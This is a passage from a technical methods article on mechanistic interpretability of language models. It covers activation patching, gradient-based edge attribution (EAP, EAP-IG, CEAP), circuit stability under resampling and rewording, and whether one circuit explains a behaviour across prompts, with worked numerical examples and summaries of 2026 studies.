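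Head C matters more than its average effect suggests. If the rest of the model contributes −1 on every prompt, the logit difference is 2.5 in Family 1 and −0.5 in Family 2, so a model that always outputs the more probable answer shows the behavior only in Family 1. Without C, the logit difference would be 1 in both families, and the behavior would appear on every prompt. C therefore lowers the rate from 100% to 50%, but a researcher who ranks heads by their average effect would discard it.

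Keeping only the successes would not help, because it leaves only Family 1, where B appears useless and C looks like an ordinary helper. Averaging the absolute values ranks C highest, at 1.5, but it hides that C works against the behavior in half of the cases, and A and B still look like partners.

In practice, nobody knows the families in advance, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts by their pattern of estimated effects before averaging. Grouping by template or outcome is a simpler starting point, because the researcher knows both without looking inside the model.

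### What patching on errors can find

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name as the indirect object in 884 of 100,000 sentences. They tested the circuit proposed by Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods, replacing the activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

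The automated methods had not filtered out the errors, but only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits were errors. Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits match errors less well than correct answers. On a set of science questions where Gemma-2-2B got 38% of the examples wrong, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate search on indirect object identification, giving errors half the total weight raised the match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the match on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Including failures in a single average is therefore not enough to explain them.

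Some of the gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small disturbance can change the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar score margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on indirect object identification remained.

Zhang and colleagues then used patching to find out what the circuit of Wang and colleagues was missing. An extended version, with 63 more combinations of head and position, reproduced 75% of the errors on new sentences, compared with 14% for the original. There were 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. On these, they patched activations from the extended circuit into the original to see whether the error appeared, and from the original into the extended circuit to see whether it disappeared. Transferring only the changed signal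 from the S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, produced the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

The object influenced this signal. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads information from a version of the sentence in which the object was "snack" instead of a word such as "bone". The extended circuit then chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object someone gives away doesn't affect who receives it, so a researcher who studied only correct answers would have had little reason to look at the object.

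These results still describe a selected group. The extended circuit misses another 56 errors in the same test set, and those errors could have different causes. Zhang and colleagues also don't claim to know which property of the object matters.

### Patching between two wordings of the same request

A corrupted prompt removes the reason for the behavior. To find out why one wording triggers the behavior and another doesn't, a researcher can instead patch between two paraphrases that both keep that reason. In the running example, the two conversations would share the question and the correct first answer. The user would then say "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" in one, where the model gives in, and "Are you certain about that?" in the other, where it doesn't.

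Two research groups published experiments of this kind in 2026. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 158 pairs of equivalent questions about chest X-rays on which MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images, changed its answer between yes and no. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in layer 17 whose activation changed along with the answer. Removing the feature's contribution recovered 45% of the difference in the yes-minus-no margin on average, but fully reversed only 15% of the changed answers.

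Their companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), works through one of these pairs. The margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", while the feature's activation rose from 0 to 268. Removing the change in this feature from the run on the second question moved the margin to 2.0. That is enough to turn the answer back into a yes, but it covers only 28% of the distance:

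$$\frac{2.0 - (-0.625)}{8.75 - (-0.625)} = 0.28$$

Ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average. Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked 30 pairs of paraphrases with the same answer, and the feature changed in only three of them. This comparison matters because the 158 pairs were also selected by outcome, namely that the answer changed. A feature that reacted to every rewording would change in all 158 without causing the answers to differ.

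The meaning of the feature is less certain. Sadanandan and Behzadan think it distinguishes questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. It was strongly active on questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" but inactive on "Is there pleural effusion?", which also asks about presence. The difference may also begin before layer 17. When they trained the model to answer paraphrases consistently, changing the early layers reduced the differences in margin more than changing the layers around 17.

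In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 policy statements in six ways. Four kept the meaning, for example by changing active to passive voice, and two reversed it, for example by adding "not". Four open models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, with thirty ratings sampled per prompt. The researchers then patched activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position in the middle and later layers restored the original ratings best, while replacing only the output of an attention or MLP layer had much weaker effects.

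Huang and colleagues' choice of prompts limits what their results can show about paraphrases. They dropped every kind of rewriting that rarely changed a model's stance, because the averages would have been unstable. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, the larger models in the study, this left only the two kinds that reverse the meaning, and they patched these only where the model had correctly reversed its stance. The results for the larger models therefore show how a correct change of stance reaches the output, but not why a paraphrase would change the stance.

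Where they patched is also a limitation. The final vector at the last position determines the rating, so copying it restores the original rating in any model, whatever caused the change. Patching a little earlier copies most of the finished answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where a patch is enough to restore the stance, not where the sensitivity to wording originates. They also suggest that different rewritings share most of the later mechanism, because patching works at similar layers for each. This could be true, but patching would probably work at similar layers whenever it copies a nearly finished answer.

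### Matching token positions

Huang and colleagues patched only the last position because their statements had different numbers of tokens. Objections also vary in length. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" is longer than "Are you certain about that?", so many of its tokens have no counterpart.

The text before the objection is easy to match, but patching it changes nothing. In these models, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations on the shared question and first answer are the same in both conversations. The researcher can instead patch text after the objection. If both conversations end with the same request to give the final answer as a single letter, the tokens of that request can be matched one by one, counting from the end. The matched tokens still sit at slightly different positions in the conversation, so the patch also transfers this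 shift. To measure the effect of the shift alone, the researcher can patch between two wordings of the objection that have the same difference in length, where the model gives in after both.

Another solution is to write prompts of equal length. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) pairs each prompt that uses a familiar word in a conflicting sense with a neutral prompt that has the same number of tokens and the same candidate answers. The prompts differ at only two positions. According to the study, patching these positions in early layers comes close to swapping the input words, so it would restore the behavior without showing anything about how the model processes them. The study therefore also patches a position where both prompts have the same token, and compares the result with that of patching in an activation from an unrelated item.

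A control prompt can show whether a patch transfers too much. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) takes an activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly and patches it into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies but is implicit and one where it has been removed. The patch counts as specific only if it shifts the log-probability gap between the answers by more than 1 where the constraint applies and by no more than 1 where it has been removed. For objections, the control could be the neutral remark "I think that answer is short". If the patch makes the model drop its correct answer there too, it probably transferred the decision to change the answer rather than the model's reaction to being challenged.

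### A procedure for selecting the prompts

These problems suggest a way to choose prompts for studying objections once the researcher has written a contrasting prompt for each objection.

1. **Sample by template.** Use the same questions with every wording of the objection, and fix the number of prompts per wording before looking at any replies. Otherwise the wordings that work most often will dominate the set. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at one position in both directions takes 290 runs per pair, so the number of pairs may have to be modest. In that case it is better to reduce the number of questions per wording than to drop wordings.

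2. **Record every exclusion.** Note how many prompts were lost because the first answer was wrong, the reply had the wrong format or the tokens could not be matched, and measure the behavior rate among the lost prompts where possible. Suppose the model gives in on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and 600 prompts pass the token check. If the rate among those is 75%, the rate among the 400 excluded prompts is only 37.5%. The patching results would then describe a set on which the behavior is much more common than in the original one.

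3. **Keep the failures as a separate group.** Sort the prompts by logit difference into those that clearly show the behavior, those that clearly don't and those that are nearly tied. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions not to use a certain word, patches 250 prompts and takes half of them from failures and half from successes where enough are available. Equal groups make comparisons easier, but an overall average has to restore the original weights. With a rate of 0.6, a head with an effect of 2 on successes and 0 on failures has an average effect of 1.2, not 1.

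4. **Patch every group in both directions.** The contrast should be the same in all groups. As a check, the researcher should replace an activation with its own value, which must leave the output unchanged. Effects should be given as changes in the logit difference, not as percentages of the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, which is most likely to be small among the failures.

5. **Report the effects by wording and outcome before averaging.** The uncertainty should reflect the number of independent pairs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this in an experiment on rhymes with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. For the largest model, the best patch had a success rate of 0.74 with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.93. Groups that the researcher discovers by looking at the effects need a test on new prompts, because some differences between groups will always appear by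 chance.

6. **Patch between paraphrases.** For each question, choose a wording after which the model gives in and one after which it doesn't, and patch in both directions. One direction tests whether an activation can cause the model to give in, and the other whether it can prevent this. Pairs of wordings with the same outcome serve as controls. If a patch between two wordings that both make the model give in changes the logit difference just as much, the component responds to wording in general, and its effect doesn't explain why only some objections succeed.

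## What does an attribution score mean when it is averaged over prompts?

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly would take more than 32 million runs for 1,000 pairs of prompts, so most studies estimate each edge's effect from gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every edge. The resulting estimate for one edge on one pair is its attribution score. To find a circuit for a set of prompts, researchers usually average these scores over the pairs and keep the edges with the largest averages.

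### Estimating an effect from gradients

The simplest method is edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced and which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, set out to improve. For a clean prompt $x_1$ and a corrupted prompt $x_0$, EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's two activations by the gradient on the clean prompt:

$$A_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \left[a_e(x_1)-a_e(x_0)\right]\cdot\nabla_{a_e}M(x_1)$$

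where $M$ is a score such as the logit difference. An edge that supports the behavior gets a positive attribution score. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 3,000 passes for 1,000 pairs.

EAP assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from one activation to the other. This goes wrong when $M$ has leveled off at the clean prompt. The gradient there is close to 0, and so is the attribution score, even if corrupting the edge would change the output a lot. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. No text lies halfway between "Mary" and "John", so they blend the token embeddings instead. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). With $K$ steps and blended inputs $x^k = x_0 + \frac{k}{K}(x_1-x_0)$, the attribution score is

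$$A_{\text{IG}}(e) = \left[a_e(x_1)-a_e(x_0)\right]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla_{a_e}M(x^k)$$

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, and on six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's whole output distribution. EAP can't use this divergence because both it and its gradient are 0 on the unpatched clean prompt.

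EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, although an activation may move a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step:

$$A_{\text{CEAP}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[a_e(x^{k+1})-a_e(x^k)\right]\cdot\nabla_{a_e}M(x^k)$$

A small example, adapted from theirs and rescaled to whole numbers, shows how the three methods can differ. Two edges contribute separately to $M$, and their contributions are summed. The input moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt in three equal steps.

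| Step | Change in A's activation | Gradient for A | Change in B's activation | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge A raises $M$ by 1 in the first step, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, so its true effect is 2. Edge B has an effect of 3.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 | 3 |
| EAP | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
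| EAP-IG | 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| CEAP | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

EAP and EAP-IG both rank A above B, although B has the larger effect. EAP-IG overestimates A because A changes mostly in the second step, where it has no influence on $M$. If the clean prompt were at the end of that step, with A's gradient still at 0, EAP would score A at 0 and EAP-IG would score it at 2, while the true effect and CEAP's score would both be 1.

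Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges by the size of their effect when the output is a sum of separate branches like these. In a real model, CEAP scores are still estimates. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, but later layers transform it and make the contributions interact. Removing many edges at once also moves the activations away from the path on which CEAP measured them.

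### How the mean weights the prompts

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. As Wu and colleagues point out, averaging attribution scores over pairs therefore gives the same ranking as computing one attribution for the model's summed behavior on all the pairs. Pairs with a large $Q$, the difference in score between the clean and the corrupted prompt, can dominate this sum.

If a set of edges together carries everything the output depends on, and no edge is downstream of another, their CEAP scores add up to $Q$. In the earlier example of the objections "wrong" and "short", $Q$ was 4.5 for one question and 0.2 for another, so the first question supplies 96% of the total. An edge that accounts for half of the effect on the first question and none on the second has a mean score of 1.125, while an edge that accounts for none of the effect on the first and all of it on the second has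 a mean of only 0.1 and would probably not be included in the circuit.

Wu and colleagues also found, on three tasks in two small models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M), that when $Q$ is larger, the increase comes mainly from the highest-scoring edges. The pairs with the strongest behavior are therefore likely to have even more influence on which edges rank highest.

Dividing each pair's scores by its $Q$ gives every pair equal influence. But it also multiplies the second question's scores, and any errors in them, by five, and a pair with a $Q$ near 0 could dominate the average. Wu and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for a similar reason. Neither average describes the behavior rate, because the rate responds most to changes on prompts where the model is nearly undecided, and those prompts need not have a large $Q$.

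### From scores to a circuit

Four steps lead from the prompts to a circuit:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every pair.
2. Average the scores of each edge over the pairs.
3. Rank the edges by the absolute value of the average, so that edges which consistently work against the behavior also rank high.
4. Keep a fixed number of edges from the top, and remove any that don't lie on a path from the input to the output.

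The last step turns each edge's average score, a continuous quantity, into a decision to keep or drop the edge. Suppose a researcher keeps the three edges with the highest estimated averages, and the true averages of the top four are 1.00, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the third and fourth edges come out in the wrong order 39% of the time. The estimates then differ from the true averages by only a few hundredths, but the circuit shares two edges with the correct one, out of four that appear in either, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.5.

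When two average scores are this close, adding prompts only slowly reduces the chance of ranking them in the wrong order. Four times as many prompts would still leave a 29% chance, and reducing it to 5% would take about 34 times as many.

A small change in one edge's score can remove several edges from a circuit. If a component's only incoming edge falls below the cut-off, its outgoing edges are disconnected and drop out too. Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search, which found more faithful circuits than taking the top-ranked edges. In the version Méloux and colleagues describe, the search starts with 30 edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until the selected edges connect the input to the output. A small change in one score can therefore also change the size of the circuit.

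### Resampled, new and reworded data

Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits change with the data, using three models and three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than (the date-range task). They created 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so in each one some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They also generated new datasets with the program that generated the original, and paraphrased the prompts for two of the tasks.

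The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits from different datasets of the same kind, for the eight combinations with detailed results.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
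| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| **Average** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

If two circuits each have $n$ edges and differ in $r$ of them, their Jaccard index is $(n-r)/(n+r)$. An index of 0.561 means that about 28% of the edges change from one circuit to the other, and 0.79 means that about 12% do. Subject-verb agreement is missing from the last column and raises the other two averages. On the five combinations with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

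Part of the instability comes from the gradient estimates. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the EAP scores across prompts often exceeded their mean, whereas for exact effects it was about half the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, reducing the standard error to 5% of the mean takes 400 independent pairs, four times as many as for exact effects.

### Why would resampling disturb a circuit more than rewording?

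A paraphrased dataset contains every item from the original once, with the same facts in different words. The differences between items are therefore the same in both datasets and mostly cancel out when we compare the averages. A bootstrap dataset changes which items appear and how often, so these differences don't cancel. Paraphrasing adds an effect of wording, but much of that effect also averages out if a dataset mixes several wordings. The index can therefore be high under paraphrasing even when the circuits for individual templates differ greatly.

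This reasoning doesn't explain why new data also gave more stable circuits than bootstrapping, since two new datasets contain different items too. The averages from two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size, because bootstrapping simulates drawing new data.

The original dataset probably differs in content from the newly generated ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits for indirect object identification failed to match the model's answer on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the test with new data. Resampling the original prompts can't explain this gap, because the circuit from the original dataset already had an error rate of 65%.

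On Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, the errors were similar in both tests, but the bootstrap circuits overlapped less. Smaller original datasets would produce this pattern, but other differences could too. The results therefore show that a circuit from one dataset can be quite unstable, but are weaker evidence that resampling generally matters more than wording.

### Changing the settings

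Changing what replaces the removed activations can alter a circuit, and changing how the scores are combined as well can alter it almost completely. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges when they summed the scores over prompts and replaced activations with averages. When they took the median score and used activations from the corrupted prompts, the circuit had 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three of the 35 edges found in either one (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they matched the model's answers about equally often.

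Using the median instead of the sum changes what the circuit describes. Suppose one edge has a score of 5 on 40% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has a score of 1 on every prompt. The first edge has the higher sum, since its mean is 2 and the other's is 1. But its median is 0, so ranking by median puts it below the edge that matters on every prompt, even though it could be essential for some wordings of an objection.

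The variant of the attribution method matters too. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, standard EAP-IG gave a 20-edge circuit with 11% error. A variant that blends the activations instead of the inputs gave a 5-edge circuit with 10% error, and the two circuits shared only one edge. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, no attribution method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

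Circuits can have a low index without conflicting. In Llama-3.2-1B, one method found 7 edges for indirect object identification and another found 448. The index was 0.016, the highest possible for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. Reporting the circuit sizes and the number of shared edges distinguishes this case from the circuits with one edge in common.

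### How much does CEAP help?

Wu and colleagues tested whether CEAP makes circuits more stable when the data change. For each of the same three tasks, they built a dataset of roughly 10,000 prompts and drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from it. They then compared the circuits from the four subsets in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. They ran both CEAP and EAP-IG with 200 steps, so a coarse approximation of the gradients is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

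Across the circuit sizes Wu and colleagues tried, the CEAP circuits overlapped more than the EAP-IG circuits, or about equally. They plot each template separately and report no average improvement. They also checked that the more stable circuits still reproduced the behavior. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges to reach a given level of faithfulness for nearly all the subject-verb templates, but it had no consistent advantage in faithfulness across the other tasks and models.

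These results support using CEAP, which takes about as much compute as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. They don't show that CEAP would fix the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues didn't test the two Llama models, where that instability was worst, and they analyzed each template separately, which removes the variation between templates from the comparison.

The numerical example can explain why EAP-IG might select the wrong edge, but not why it would select a different edge each time. An error that is the same on every prompt makes a circuit wrong without making it unstable. The error adds instability only if it varies between prompts, for instance because an activation moves through the flat part of the curve on some prompts and not on others. This is plausible, but the higher overlap alone doesn't establish it.

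### Is 0.8 a sensible minimum?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 under bootstrapping. For circuits of equal size, this allows one edge in nine to change. Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets this standard, and its circuit, for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, has only one edge.

The same threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Changing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 0.75, so circuits of this size have to be identical to pass. But two random selections of 90% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.82. Interpreting the threshold therefore requires knowing the size of the circuit and the overlap expected by chance.

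An average can also hide a second circuit. If 90% of the bootstrap datasets give one circuit and 10% give another with no edges in common, the average index is still about 0.82. This could matter in practice, because the indices for GPT-2 small seemed to form several clusters. Méloux and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that the method finds different circuits for the same task.

Stability doesn't establish that a circuit is correct, either. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would have an index of 1. The subject-verb circuits in the Llama models were among the more stable under bootstrapping, but they disagreed with the full model on most prompts. Conversely, two circuits with little overlap may reproduce the behavior equally well, so Hanna and colleagues warn against using overlap as a substitute for faithfulness.

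A low index is still a useful warning against calling particular edges "the circuit", but 0.8 is hard to justify as a minimum for every study. A researcher who only claims that a group of heads is involved could accept frequent changes in the edges between them, while someone who plans to edit a single edge needs to know how often that edge is selected.

### What to report besides the mean

A report should give the standard deviation of the scores across prompts and the standard error of the mean for each edge in the circuit and each edge just below the cut-off. As with a behavior rate, the standard error has to account for prompts that share a template. If the claim is meant to cover other wordings, a bootstrap should draw whole templates, because drawing single prompts keeps the templates in nearly the same proportions every time.

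A researcher can find edges that behave like Head C in the earlier example, whose mean was 0 because opposite effects canceled out, by comparing the shares of prompts with positive and negative scores. A large mean absolute score can also point to these edges, but it can come from noise in the estimates, so the researcher should check whether the sign follows the template or the outcome, and confirm the pattern with exact patching. Exact patching is practical for a short list of edges. Patching 50 edges on 1,000 pairs takes about 50,000 runs, compared with 32 million for every edge in GPT-2 small.

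The average score and average $Q$ for each template also belong in the report. An edge might score 4 on one wording of an objection and 1 on another. If $Q$ is also four times as large for the first wording, the edge accounts for the same share of the behavior for both, but if $Q$ is equal, the model relies on the edge much more for the first wording.

Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. A simple way to do this is to count how often each edge appears in the circuits found from the bootstrap datasets, then repeat the count with a different cut-off and a different way of combining the scores. An edge that appears in 95% of the circuits under all of these settings supports a much stronger claim than one that appears in 40%, even if both are in the circuit found from the original data.

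## Does one mechanism produce the behavior on all its prompts?

An edge can be missing from half of the bootstrap circuits because its score is noisy, or because the model uses it on only some of the prompts. To find out which, researchers can search for circuits on single prompts or on groups of similar prompts and compare them. Four studies from 2026 did this with open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and their results conflict on how much the circuits differ.

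### Circuits for single prompts

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each correctly answered prompt in their indirect object identification set. The set has fifteen wordings and two name orders. The recipient's name comes first in prompts like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in prompts like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

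The ACC++ method needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the correct name. If one of these is an attention head that attends strongly to some token, the method splits the head's input into signals. Each signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head can read. The method removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below 2.5 times what it would be if the head attended equally to all available tokens. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

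In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each name order. Pythia-160M is similar in size and design, but its circuits grouped by wording, and name order made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, the two name orders separated only weakly, and several groups mixed orders and wordings. Two Gemma circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than two from the whole set. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than they tracked, although noisier tracing in this model would produce the same pattern.

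In GPT-2 small, a main copying head is part of the circuit for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. When the recipient, "Kelly", comes second, four heads mark the name with a feature that roughly means "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the last position, and the match draws the copying head's attention to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, this feature can't identify the right name, and the model relies on more general signs of parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check. The difference between the incoming signals doesn't depend on the descriptions.

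Prompts can fall into separate groups without the model using a separate algorithm for each. Franco and colleagues compared Pythia's circuits for prompts worded with "working at the" and "commuting to the". The groups were real, but much of the routing was the same: many heads had a close match in the other circuit, usually the same head playing the same role with different words.

Wu and colleagues also searched for a circuit on each prompt, using their gradient method CEAP. They took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from several templates and chose a circuit size at which the circuits deviated from the model's behavior by less than 20% on average. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. Noise alone can't explain the split, because it would also have reduced the overlap within the groups. In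 both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, circuits also differed between templates on indirect object identification and Greater-Than.

### Does a circuit work on other variants of the task?

Two circuits with different edges might still be able to replace each other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by finding a circuit on one set of prompts and measuring its faithfulness on another. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behavior that remains when the activations outside the circuit come from corrupted prompts:

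$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with all its activations replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a value below 0 means it does worse than $\varnothing$.

The researchers first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. The entity-binding prompts list which object is in which box and end in an unfinished sentence such as "Box D contains the". The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

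| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture worked on both. The mixture circuit shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. The other 2% were in neither. It was no larger than the single-task circuits, so 5% of the model's edges was probably enough for both mechanisms. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have found a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

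The same could happen within a task. To check this, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of content. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from each related variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. The table shows the results for the 136 pairs of variants, summed over three models.

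| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The pairs also aren't independent, since each variant appears in several. Any reliable shortfall counts as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

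Transfer in one direction may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Llama, for example, the circuit from the group of addition problems with three numbers also worked on problems with two, but the circuit from the group with two didn't work on problems with three. The 7 pairs where transfer failed in both directions are therefore the best evidence for different mechanisms. Four of them are among the 21 pairs on indirect object identification, where the variants included sentences with three people and sentences with letters instead of names.

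### Rewording the instructions

These variants change more than most paraphrases do. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) tests smaller changes on models that rate text from 1 to 5, for instance by grammatical acceptability. One version of the prompts rewords only the instruction, for example by turning a question about how acceptable a sentence is into a request to rate its acceptability on the same scale. Another version also rephrases the question and renames the labels that introduce the text, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

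The table gives the Jaccard index, in percent, for circuits taken from the 100 highest-ranked edges. As a reference, Feldhus and colleagues randomly split the original data into halves and compared their circuits.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | New labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence similarity | 75 | 60 | 32 |
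| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentence similarity | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| **Average** | **65** | **62** | **42** |

They conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The averages support this, but rewording gave a lower overlap than resampling in four rows and a higher one in two. The comparison also favors a higher overlap for rewording, because the reworded prompts contained the same sentences as the originals, whereas the two halves of the data contained different sentences and only half as many. As in the paraphrase test by Méloux and colleagues, differences between items therefore cancel out for rewording but not for resampling. The result shows that the effect of wording is modest, but does not show that it is zero.

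Changing the labels as well had a much larger effect. The remaining overlap of 42% is within the range of 24% to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues report for circuits from different judging tasks. By this measure, replacing "Sentence:" with "Input:" and rephrasing the question changed the circuit about as much as switching from grammar to entailment would. It seems implausible that the model's way of judging changed that much. Some edges may help the model find the text it has to rate, and these could change with the labels even if the judging stays the same.

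### Why the studies disagree

The answer depends partly on how the prompts differ. Rewording an instruction to rate grammar doesn't change the operation required. In indirect object identification, swapping the order of the names changes which position holds the answer, so a rule such as "take the second name" stops working. Adding a third person or an eighth box can require additional steps. For objections, "I don't think that's right" and "That doesn't seem right" differ only in wording, whereas "My professor says you're wrong" adds a source whose authority the model might take into account.

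Averaging over prompts can also affect how much circuits overlap. Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while the other two studies averaged over hundreds of prompts before selecting edges. Suppose every prompt uses the same 20 core edges and 20 others that vary at random among 400 candidates, and each edge a prompt uses scores 1. Circuits for two prompts then share about 21 of 59 edges, an index of 0.36. After averaging over many prompts, each core edge still scores 1 and each of the others scores about 0.05, so the top 20 edges are the same in every dataset and the index is 1. Both values are correct, but the first reflects how much the computation varies between prompts, while the second describes the part that recurs.

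An average can also combine components that no single prompt uses together, like heads A and B in the earlier example with two prompt families. If both datasets contain the same mixture of mechanisms, their circuits will agree closely even though the prompts within each dataset use different mechanisms.

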